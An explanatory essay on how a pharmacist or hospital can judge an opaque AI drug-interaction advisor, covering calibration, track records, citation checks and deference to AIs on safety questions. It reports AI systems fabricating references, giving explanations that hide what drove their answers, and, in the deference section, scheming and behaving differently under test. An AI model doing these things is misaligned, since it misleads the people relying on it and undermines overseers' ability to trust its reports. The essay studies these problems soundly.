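Repeating a question and rephrasing it also test different things. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on picking out important genes from the same data, using two similarly worded prompts. Each prompt gave very stable results from run to run, but the two sets of results differed. The prompts had slightly different emphasis, which may account for part of the difference. Someone who ran only one of them thirty times would have seen consistent answers and not learned that rewording the prompt changed them.

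### Asking until the answer is welcome

Repeating a question is useful only if the user counts all the answers. Suppose the advisor answers "safe" nine times in ten for harmless pairs of drugs and one time in ten for dangerous pairs. A single "safe" is then decent evidence that a pair is harmless, because a harmless pair is nine times as likely as a dangerous one to get that answer.

Now suppose a hurried colleague wants to release the drug. He asks up to ten times, stops as soon as he sees "safe", and reports only that answer. He is almost certain to get it if the pair is harmless, but if the answers vary independently, he also has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of getting it for a dangerous pair. A harmless pair is therefore only about one and a half times as likely as a dangerous one to lead to his report of "safe", which makes the report very weak evidence. If he were willing to keep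 asking indefinitely, he would get "safe" for every pair, and his report would be no evidence of safety.

Rewording a question until the answer improves does the same damage, and is harder to notice because each new wording can look like an honest clarification. The pharmacist can avoid this by deciding in advance how many times she will ask and in which words. Vendors can make the same mistake with test scores. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models support clinical claims with quotations, ran every model three times, and on one measure Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1, 43.4 and 43.2. A vendor that published only the best run would have reported a score about six points higher than the worst.

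### Choosing the field

A user can identify a human expert's field from the job title, but with a general-purpose model she has to choose a class of questions similar to hers and find out how well the system answers them. A question about a drug interaction, for example, belongs to many such classes: medical questions, drug interactions, interactions between rarely combined drugs, and interactions between those two drugs in a patient of a particular age. The system's success rate may differ between these classes, and the question itself doesn't determine which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

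Testing an advisor on too broad a class of questions can hide its weak spots. Suppose a test has 1,000 drug pairs, 950 common and 50 rare. An advisor that gets 25 of the common pairs and 25 of the rare ones wrong scores 95%, although it is wrong on half the rare pairs. Real models are uneven in this way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on a general capabilities index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

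A class that is too narrow contains too few cases to judge a system by. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,042 questions across ten areas of law. Only 55 of them pose a legal problem that calls for a full written analysis, and only two of those concern family law, so a divorce lawyer in Bogotá could learn almost nothing from them about how well a system handles such problems.

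The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but a vendor who has seen the results can pick a class in which its system scores well. To prevent this, the pharmacist should choose the features that define her class before she looks at any scores, based on what plausibly makes a question harder, such as a rare combination. She can pool neighboring classes if their scores barely differ.

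The class of question also includes its form. In the Colombian test, the best model scored 0.905 on multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on free-text answers. The two scores measure different things, so 0.45 does not mean most of the answers were wrong. But only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and some of the others did not exist. A pharmacist who types free-text questions should not rely on a multiple-choice score.

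### When test scores fail to carry over

A public test loses much of its value through contamination, which happens when its questions and answers get into a model's training data and the model may reproduce the answers from memory. Developers may also train a model for a particular test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Interaction tables are public, so the advisor's training data probably included some. This does no harm when the pharmacist's drug pair is in one of those tables, since she needs only accurate recall. But a high score on pairs from the tables is weak evidence that the advisor is right about other pairs.

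A hospital buyer without access to a system's training data can still check for contamination, meaning that the data included the test questions. She can ask the system questions that have never been public, such as cases from the hospital's own files. A much lower score on these is a warning sign, although the new questions may simply be harder. Buyers often can't judge the test itself. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

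A test score may also not apply when a system is used under different conditions. Manrique and colleagues, for example, tested every model without internet access, so their results may not hold for a product that searches the web.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

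A month earlier, Hong and colleagues had found that the preceding versions, which were also close on the index, both averaged 65% on such tasks. Models with similar index scores therefore performed equally well on work tasks in October but very differently in November. The October round had only eleven tasks, all from one organization, and a hospital might find a different gap or none. In the Colombian study, by contrast, multiple-choice scores predicted very well which models would do better on free text, but they made all the models look more reliable than they were. Benchmarks can help a hospital shortlist advisors, but it should test the finalists on its own questions.

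### The pharmacist's question

| What she needs to know | What she can do herself | What only the vendor or developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which version answered | Save its name and the time; repeat a fixed set of questions | A dated log of every change |
| What instructions, tools and settings it had | Note whatever the screen shows | The hidden instructions and full settings |
| What it asserted | Ask repeatedly in several wordings and keep every answer | Nothing, if she saw the answers herself |
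| Whether anyone tested it on questions like hers | Try a sample with known answers | Earlier test results, by type of question and version |
| Whether it had met the test questions before | Try unpublished questions | A search of the training data |

The vendor may be unable to fill in the last column, because many vendors build on another company's model and may not hear of every change to it. A hospital negotiating a contract can insist on this information more easily than a pharmacist with a patient waiting.

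She asks her own question in four wordings, with five new conversations for each, which takes perhaps fifteen minutes by hand and much less with a script. Suppose 17 answers are "safe" and three are "safe if kidney function is normal", all three from the wording that mentions that the patient is 81. A careful reader would conclude that the advisor's claim has a condition that most of its answers left out. A recent blood test shows that this patient's kidneys are working normally, so the claim covers him.

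She has a weaker answer to the field question. The vendor advertises 95% accuracy on drug interactions, but that figure is for last year's version, tested on drug pairs from a public table that doesn't include hers. She has no evidence of how often the current version is right about drugs that doctors rarely combine.

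## Measuring expertise from a record of checked answers

The pharmacist can find out how often the advisor is right without access to its internals. Someone asks the system questions, establishes the right answers by other means, and counts how many of the system's answers match. This measures accuracy whether the system worked from pharmacology, reproduced a table it had seen in training, or did something nobody can describe. Walton's expertise question can therefore be answered even when the source is opaque.

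With human experts, most people skip the counting and look at credentials. A dispute among argumentation theorists shows why that is risky.

### Whether an expert's word is good evidence

Mizrahi (2013) argues in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* that an expert's word is weak evidence unless it makes a claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on experts shows it doesn't. He asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time.

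Mizrahi's best-known evidence is Philip Tetlock's long study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, most of whom did no better than "a dart-throwing chimpanzee". He also cites a finding that senior doctors predicted elderly patients' wishes for end-of-life care no better than interns did. Fixed procedures often beat expert judgment. At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff were 70% better at recognizing chest pain that was not a heart attack when they followed a decision procedure than when they used their own judgment.

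Some of this evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Mizrahi cites a 1 in 12 chance that a doctor's diagnosis is wrong enough to cause significant harm. That is alarming, but a doctor who avoids such errors 11 times in 12 does much better than a coin toss. In *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, a later reply to a critic, Mizrahi (2019) argues that experts who do no better than novices do no better than chance, because novices are guessing. But interns aren't guessing about their patients, and someone who guesses among ten possible diagnoses won't be right half the time.

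Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, objects that experts also report established facts, which they are far more likely to get right than risky predictions. He adds that Mizrahi's studies come almost entirely from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many influences interact. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, similarly concludes that the evidence discredits experts' predictions but not expert opinion in general. The pharmacist's question is closer to a matter of established fact than to an election forecast, so the evidence gives less reason to doubt an expert's answer to it.

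Seidel also distinguishes being an expert from being taken for one. If an expert is defined as somebody who is usually right, then expert opinion is reliable by definition, and no study could show otherwise. Seidel recognizes this danger, and Mizrahi dismisses such a definition as a case of "no true Scotsman". The definition also doesn't help the pharmacist, who would still have to find out whether her source is usually right.

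Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, argues that Mizrahi's thesis is true but trivial. Mizrahi counts an argument as one from expert opinion only if it rests on a bare opinion, with no supporting evidence or agreement among other experts. The thesis therefore amounts to the claim that weak arguments from expert opinion are weak. Makuła seems right about the classification, but the pharmacist has only a bare opinion when her screen shows "safe" and nothing more.

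Seidel agrees with the other side that a source deserves trust only if it is reliable, and he says that studies of experts' track records give laypeople "decisive evidence" about whom to trust. Credentials substitute for that evidence. A pharmacy degree is a good sign because people who hold one have generally known more about drugs than people who don't. Nobody has established a similar link between an AI developer's reputation and its system's accuracy on rare drug pairs, so the hospital needs the system's track record.

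### Signs to discard

A sign of expertise is useful only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Learning to talk like a pharmacist takes years, and most people who can do it have learned some pharmacology along the way. But a language model can sound like an expert on any subject, whether or not its answers are right.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, measured how style alone affects people's ratings of advice. They wrote advice on eight personal-finance decisions in the styles of a neutral AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning the same. The 285 American participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. Participants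 who saw no source label still rated the planner's style higher on eight of the ten. The differences were small to moderate, at most 0.6 of a standard deviation.

Some of this preference is reasonable, since advice that is easier to read is better in one respect. But participants also thought the planner's version was less likely to cause financial harm, even though it recommended the same thing. They also rated the AI-style text higher for overall quality when it had an expert label than when it had no label.

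*Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a longer analysis of the experiment, points out that anyone can reproduce a professional presentation without the expertise or accountability behind it. It also reports that style, labels and the type of decision together explained only about 10 to 15% of the variation in participants' judgments of quality, trust and reliance. The participants read short invented cases and risked no money, so the effect on real decisions could be larger or smaller.

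When she judges the advisor's accuracy, the pharmacist should give no weight to:

- fluent prose
- technical vocabulary and the layout of a clinical report
- length and detail, which a system can add to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one
- words such as "expert" or "clinical-grade" in the product's name
- expressions of certainty, until somebody has compared them with results

### What 200 checked answers show

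Suppose the hospital assembles 200 pairs of drugs that are rarely combined. Its specialists establish from case files and the research literature that 150 of the pairs are safe together and 50 are not. A pharmacist then asks the advisor about each pair, keeping to the wording and version she will use in practice.

| | Advisor said "safe" | Advisor said "not safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pairs | 147 | 3 | 150 |
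| Unsafe pairs | 9 | 41 | 50 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The advisor is right on 147 + 41 = 188 pairs, or 94%. Another 200 pairs would have given a slightly different figure, so the hospital should calculate a 95% interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions. If p is the observed proportion and n the number of cases, its limits are

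(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 188 out of 200 this gives about 90 to 97%.

Accuracy isn't the most important measure, though. An advisor that said "safe" to everything would score 75% on this test but be useless, because it would miss every dangerous pair. Adding more safe pairs would raise its score without making it any better at spotting danger.

To see how well the advisor spots danger, the pharmacist has to look at the unsafe pairs alone. The advisor passed 9 of the 50 as safe, or 18%. With only 50 pairs, the interval is wide, from about 10% to 31%, so the hospital can't tell whether the advisor misses one dangerous pair in ten or nearly one in three. To halve the width of the interval, it would need roughly four times as many unsafe pairs.

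When the screen shows "safe", the pharmacist wants to know how often that verdict is wrong. In the test it was wrong in 9 of 156 cases, or 5.8%. A quarter of the test pairs were unsafe, so a "safe" verdict lowered the chance that a pair was unsafe from 25% to 5.8%. The 5.8% figure depends on how common unsafe pairs are. If the advisor keeps the same error rates and only 5% of the pairs she asks about are unsafe, a "safe" verdict will be wrong about 1% of the time. If half of them are unsafe, it will be wrong about 16% of the time. She therefore needs to estimate what share of the pairs she asks about are unsafe, which she can't learn from the advisor's test results.

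The hospital should also test its current method on the same 200 pairs. This comparison is the useful part of Mizrahi's point about decision procedures. If the existing interaction software misses only one unsafe pair out of 50, the advisor is a poor replacement for it, whatever the advisor's overall accuracy.

The specialists can also make mistakes. If they misclassify four of the 200 pairs, a perfect advisor will score 98%, and an advisor that makes only the same four mistakes will score 100%. Most of the test's expense is the specialists' time. At ten minutes a pair, they need about 33 hours, while a computer can collect the advisor's answers in a few minutes.

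### When the record shows no errors

Now suppose an updated advisor catches all 50 unsafe pairs in the test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero.

A system that misses a share e of unsafe pairs has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of catching all n of the unsafe pairs it is tested on. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for e gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n cases with no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that confidence level, fifty cases with no misses rule out a miss rate above about 6%, but not one of 4%.

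Under this rule, the hospital needs 300 unsafe pairs without a single miss to claim a miss rate below 1%. If a quarter of the pairs it collects are unsafe, it must check 1,200 pairs, which takes 200 hours at ten minutes each. It can save time by seeking out unsafe pairs, because the miss rate depends only on them. But it must then use the real proportion of unsafe pairs to work out how far to trust a "safe" verdict.

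The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. If 20 of the 50 unsafe pairs involve the same blood thinner, an advisor may catch all 20 by knowing one fact, so the test provides much less information than 50 independent pairs would.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

The pharmacist can learn the advisor's average accuracy from its record. To find out which answers are less reliable, she can ask the system how confident it is in each one. Its reply is useful if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise for other confidence levels.

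The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if right and 0.81 if wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is lowest when the stated probability is also q, so overstating or understating confidence raises it.

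A calibrated advisor may still be useless. In the hospital's test, 75% of the pairs are safe, so an advisor that gave every pair a 75% chance of being safe would be perfectly calibrated. It would have a Brier score of 0.1875, but it would not distinguish the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. A useful advisor must also give higher probabilities of safety to the safe pairs than to the unsafe ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state a probability with every answer. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence would also score 0.1875 here. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

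The benchmark's headline finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the difference between the top two is too small to show in their rounded scores. Several of the five models below the baseline were reasonably accurate, which is better evidence that an accurate model can be poorly calibrated. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so a vendor that switches to a smaller, cheaper model may make both the answers and the stated confidence worse.

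Good calibration on quiz questions may not extend to problems at the limit of a system's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It produced nine, or 10.3%, with an interval of 5.5% to 18.5%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

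The request may have inflated the probabilities, because the model had to find a hundred problems that it could rate at 50% or more. Its ratings still helped predict which problems it would solve. A randomly chosen problem that it solved had a 71% chance of having a higher rating than a randomly chosen problem that it failed to solve, compared with 50% if the ratings were uninformative. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

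The pharmacist can use confidence in the same way, to decide which answers to check first. She can also correct the advisor's stated confidence. If the advisor is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, she should read "95%" as 80%. This correction requires many checked answers at each level of confidence, and Khaitan and colleagues had only one problem rated at 90% or above. The correction also has to be redone for each new version of the advisor. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on computing tasks, describes an easy way to collect the figures, which is to ask a model for its probability of success five times before each task, average the replies, and compare the average with its success rate over repeated attempts.

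*Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know* (Botting, 2018), a contribution to the Mizrahi debate, argues that an expert's testimony cannot justify more confidence in the listener than the expert has. So if the advisor says that a pair is "probably safe, 70%", a colleague who writes "safe" in the patient's notes is expressing more confidence than the advisor did. Mizrahi replies that an expert's confidence is different from how well the expert's word supports the claim. That is true, and it is the reason for checking stated confidence against results. But the colleague would still need other evidence to justify dropping the 70%.

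### Questions that nobody can check soon

Measuring expertise this way depends on somebody establishing the right answers. Suppose the hospital's director asks the advisor whether to close the night pharmacy and rely on remote staff for the next ten years. The results will take years to appear, and nobody will ever see what the other choice would have led to.

AI developers have a harder version of this problem, because they want AI systems to judge strategy and to do research on the safety of other AI systems. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the name "deference argument" to one way of justifying this. A developer that wants to release a powerful system must argue that it won't cause a catastrophe. When the system becomes too complex for people to assess, the developer may point to AI advisors that judge it to be safe. The argument has two premises about the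 advisors:

- They can judge safety at least as reliably as the human decision-makers.
- They are trustworthy, in that they consistently give judgments of that quality when they can.

This is an argument from expert opinion with an AI as the expert. Its standard is comparative, which is sensible because the realistic alternative is a committee that can also be wrong. Clymer and colleagues say that competence "should be easy to verify by observing the behavior" of the advisors, who must show expertise, judgment and calibration in a variety of contexts. They think trustworthiness is harder to verify, because developers can test it only on tasks that people can evaluate and must then assume that it extends to tasks that people can't, such as judging thousands of pages of technical research.

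An advisor may do excellent work on problems with known answers and poor work on problems without them, and people can't detect this from its work on the first kind. Competence is easy to verify only when people can grade the answers, but deference is most useful for questions they can't grade. Clymer and colleagues suggest closing this gap in small steps, with each trusted system helping to develop and assess a slightly stronger one, although small errors could still build up.

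Greenblatt and Stastny (2026), in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, ask how developers could test systems for this kind of work. They assume that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives people to pursue its own aims. They also set aside other problems that would make tests misleading, including systems that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. These are large assumptions, and without them good results could be an act. Given them, the proposals are mostly ways to find questions that people can grade and that resemble the ones they can't.

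- **Similar fields.** Developers could remove everything about a mature subject, such as string theory, from a system's training data and see how far it gets from an early starting point. Experts already know where the subject went. The trouble is removing every trace of it, and Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training a system from scratch on data from before a very early date if filtering fails.
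- **Unpublished research.** Some organizations have done conceptual research that they never released. A system that reproduces or improves on it can't have memorized it, though there is only so much of this material.
- **Work trials.** The system does smaller pieces of the actual job, and experts judge the results. This is how employers assess people, but employers have a lifetime's experience of how human abilities vary and little experience of how AI abilities do.
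- **Narrow exams.** Examiners pose a few hard conceptual problems and ask whether the system reaches the conclusions that careful people reach, or can defend different ones. Such exams are cheap to repeat, but a developer who tunes a system to pass them may teach it to imitate human opinion, mistakes included.
- **Forecasting.** The system predicts events after the period its data covers. Forecasts need some of the same judgment as strategy, and time supplies the answers. The test says most about general judgment if nobody has trained the system on forecasting directly.

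Large projects are especially hard to grade. Greenblatt and Stastny note that a trial could run for a fifth as long as the intended period of deference, so developers would have to extrapolate only fivefold in time. But in that time a fast AI system could finish work that would take many people several years, and people might need years to check it. They expect such tests to help developers improve their systems, but don't expect them to provide high levels of assurance.

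Another approach, when the correct answers are unknown, is to grade an AI's answers against the consensus of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI news reporting at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations. Experts used shared written standards to grade the neutrality of answers, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automated grader matched their consensus fairly well. But a high grade means that experts would approve of an answer, which is evidence that the answer is right only if the experts are reliable on that subject. Tetlock found that experts are not reliable on long-range political forecasts.

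### Whether success carries over

Research on human experts gives some reason for caution. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is valid when the subject has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Strategy often meets neither condition. AI systems may have a similar weakness, because they are easier to train on tasks that somebody can grade, such as writing computer programs that either run or don't. Skill at those tasks may include some general good judgment, but it may consist largely of habits that work only when there is a clear test of success.

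In the mathematics study, when ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated its chances of success, it often treated a plausible first step as most of a proof. Khaitan and colleagues could detect this because a proof is either valid or not. In a plan for a hospital, readers might take the same mistake for insight.

Greenblatt and Stastny propose measuring how well good performance carries over from work that humans can check to work they cannot. A developer would train versions of a system with weaker and stronger human oversight, on shorter and longer tasks, and then plot how well each version does as the work gets harder to check. If results barely depend on the quality of oversight, the developer has some reason to expect good work on tasks that humans cannot oversee. If results fall steadily as oversight weakens, that is a warning that the system may do worse on those tasks. Only someone who controls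 the training can run this experiment.

A hospital can do a simpler version with the 200 pairs by sorting them by how long the specialists took to settle each one. Suppose the advisor got 97 of 100 right where the answer took minutes, 66 of 70 where it took hours, and 25 of 30 where it took days. The total is still 188, but accuracy falls from 97% to 94% to 83%. For a pair that no specialist has settled, the overall figure of 94% would be far too optimistic. Even 83% may be too optimistic, since the interval around it runs from about 66% to 93% and the trend is downward. If accuracy had stayed level across the three groups, the hospital would have some reason to trust the advisor a little beyond the range it had tested, though not on a different kind of question, such as whether to close the night pharmacy.

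The director can still make some use of the advisor by splitting that question into parts. She can ask it to estimate how many urgent prescriptions arrive after midnight and how long remote staff take to answer a call, both of which the hospital can check within a month. If the estimates prove accurate, she can rely on the advisor for similar figures. But the advisor has no record of judging whether the savings are worth the added risk to patients at night, so its record gives her no reason to prefer its view to her own on that question.

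## Checking the evidence behind an answer

Walton's backup evidence question asks whether an expert's assertion is based on evidence. When a colleague tells the pharmacist that a trial found no interaction between two drugs, she normally assumes that the trial exists, that he is offering it as his reason, and that it is what convinced him. With an opaque advisor she can't take these together, so she has to ask three questions:

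- Is there evidence for the claim that anyone can check?
- What reasons does the system state?
- Did those reasons produce the answer?

She can often determine whether there is checkable evidence, because the contents of a trial report are the same no matter who pointed her to it. She can get stated reasons by asking for them, but their value is uncertain. She mostly cannot tell whether the answer was actually based on those reasons, although she can sometimes show that it was not.

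### A claim that needs no deference

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture is about functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can undo the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

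Alpöge's function takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

- z(1 + xy)³ + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Cook (2026) describes the check in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. A "tedious but simple" calculus exercise shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Arithmetic then shows that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the function has no inverse. For the second input, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4.

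The mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the function "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), but he thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. By his count, 1,299 terms of the determinant have to vanish, and a function of this size has far fewer coefficients to adjust. Someone who checks the function doesn't need to know how Claude found it, how often Claude is right about algebra, or whether other experts agree.

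Cook also asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, presumably because its training data predated the discovery of one. Anyone who deferred to that reply would have been wrong, and could have avoided the mistake by doing the arithmetic.

### How much trust each kind of evidence needs

Few claims are this easy to check. The table lists kinds of evidence an AI system might supply, starting with those that usually require the least trust.

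| Evidence | How to check it | What the checker still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Run the proof-checking program | The program, and that the formal statement means what it seems to mean |
| A counterexample | Do the calculation | That it contradicts the claim in question and not a similar one |
| Code that runs | Try it on inputs with known results | That it also works on other inputs |
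| A quotation | Find it in the source | That the source is right and the context doesn't change the meaning |
| An argument that needs expert reading | Ask an expert | The expert |

The order isn't strict, because a counterexample small enough to check by hand arguably needs less trust than a proof that only a computer can check.

In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but a person has to judge whether the definitions match what was meant. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Alpöge's counterexample with a program called Isabelle. They had Isabelle calculate a determinant from formulas they had typed in, and also prove that those formulas were the function's true derivatives. Without that second step, the result might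 have been about something that only looked like a Jacobian determinant. Their proof covers every dimension from three upwards. The conjecture is still open in dimension two, which a reader who saw only the headline "Jacobian conjecture false" could easily miss.

The same gap can appear in hospital software. Suppose a vendor has a machine-checked proof that its program never recommends more than the maximum dose in its table. The proof is worth having, but it doesn't show that the doses in the table are right.

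### Checking citations

Nobody can prove that two drugs are safe together, so the pharmacist will mostly be looking at references to studies. AI systems still invent many of these. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of fabricated responses ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it answered only about half the requests, so about one in five of the references it supplied was fabricated.

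Invented references can get past experts too. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, cites an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Peer reviewers had missed them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that papers posted to four large archives in 2025 contained more than 146,932 invented references. It also notes that a made-up title is the easiest kind of error to detect. It takes longer to discover that a real paper doesn't support the claim, because somebody has to read it.

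This second kind of error is common even when a system searches the web. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews for medical questions. Of 12,175 statements with a citation that could be checked, the cited page supported only 47.1%. An automated judge decided which statements were supported, and it will have made some mistakes, but probably too few to change the overall result. Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, may do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which these agents' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a harder one on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

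The pharmacist can check a reference as follows.

1. Search for the title in a bibliographic database. If it isn't there, try a second one before calling it a fabrication. Automated checkers raise false alarms, as the organizers of another conference, ICLR, found in 2026.
2. Compare the authors, journal and year with the database record.
3. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim. If the advisor gave a quotation, search for its exact words.
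4. Check that the passage covers the same drugs, doses and kind of patient.
5. Search for studies that point the other way, since the advisor chose which ones to mention.

A cited page can open and look relevant without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored research agents separately on whether their links worked, whether the pages were on topic and whether the pages supported the claims. When the agents searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell, but their scores for working links and relevance hardly changed. A long report full of working links may therefore be less accurate than a short one.

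A claim that fails the check may still be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims had support in pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. Claims without support in any retrieved page were less accurate on average than the others, so a failed check gives the pharmacist reason to doubt the claim and do her own search.

Suppose the advisor gives her three references to support its answer of "safe". One doesn't exist. Another is a real trial, but it included only healthy volunteers under 40, and her patient is 81. The third describes 60 elderly patients who took both drugs without harm. This is real evidence, just as good as if she had found it herself, but by the rule of three, 60 patients without harm can rule out only rates of harm above about 5%.

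### What stated reasons are worth

If the system gives a reason for its answer, such as that the two drugs leave the body by different routes, the pharmacist can look up whether that is true. She might also take the reason as a guide to how the system decides, which would help her predict its answers about other patients.

The quality of the writing is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound or the answer is correct. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam, with a red herring in some versions of the questions. The red herring made the substance of the models' reasoning worse and their answers less accurate, but their explanations remained as coherent as before.

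Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In the same experiment, models were about six percentage points more accurate when the question asked for an explanation, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which such requests made models less accurate. If a hospital has tested the advisor on questions that ask only for a verdict, the results may no longer apply when staff add "and explain why" to the question. Staff should therefore get the verdict first and ask for the reasons in a follow-up message.

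Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to measure how much an explanation reveals about a system's decisions. They gave a model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. They then changed one or two details of the case and had other models predict what the first model would say, both with and without seeing its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

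gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 of the possible 20 percentage points, or 25%. Across 18 models the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decided. A model's own explanation was also more useful than one written by a different model, even a stronger one. But depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong.

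GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations in response to a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the stated principle can't have determined the model's choices.

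### Whether the reasons produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. Since 2023, researchers have tested for this by adding something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports one large recent test of this kind, which put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

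1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
4. Read the model's reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models weren't clearly better than smaller ones. It also varied by hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key to 53.9% for those attributed to a professor and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

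These rates also depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, whereas Young found 74.8% for the same model, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. A hospital shouldn't treat any of these figures as the faithfulness rate of its own advisor. But in nearly every test of this kind, a substantial share of explanations left out something that changed the answer.

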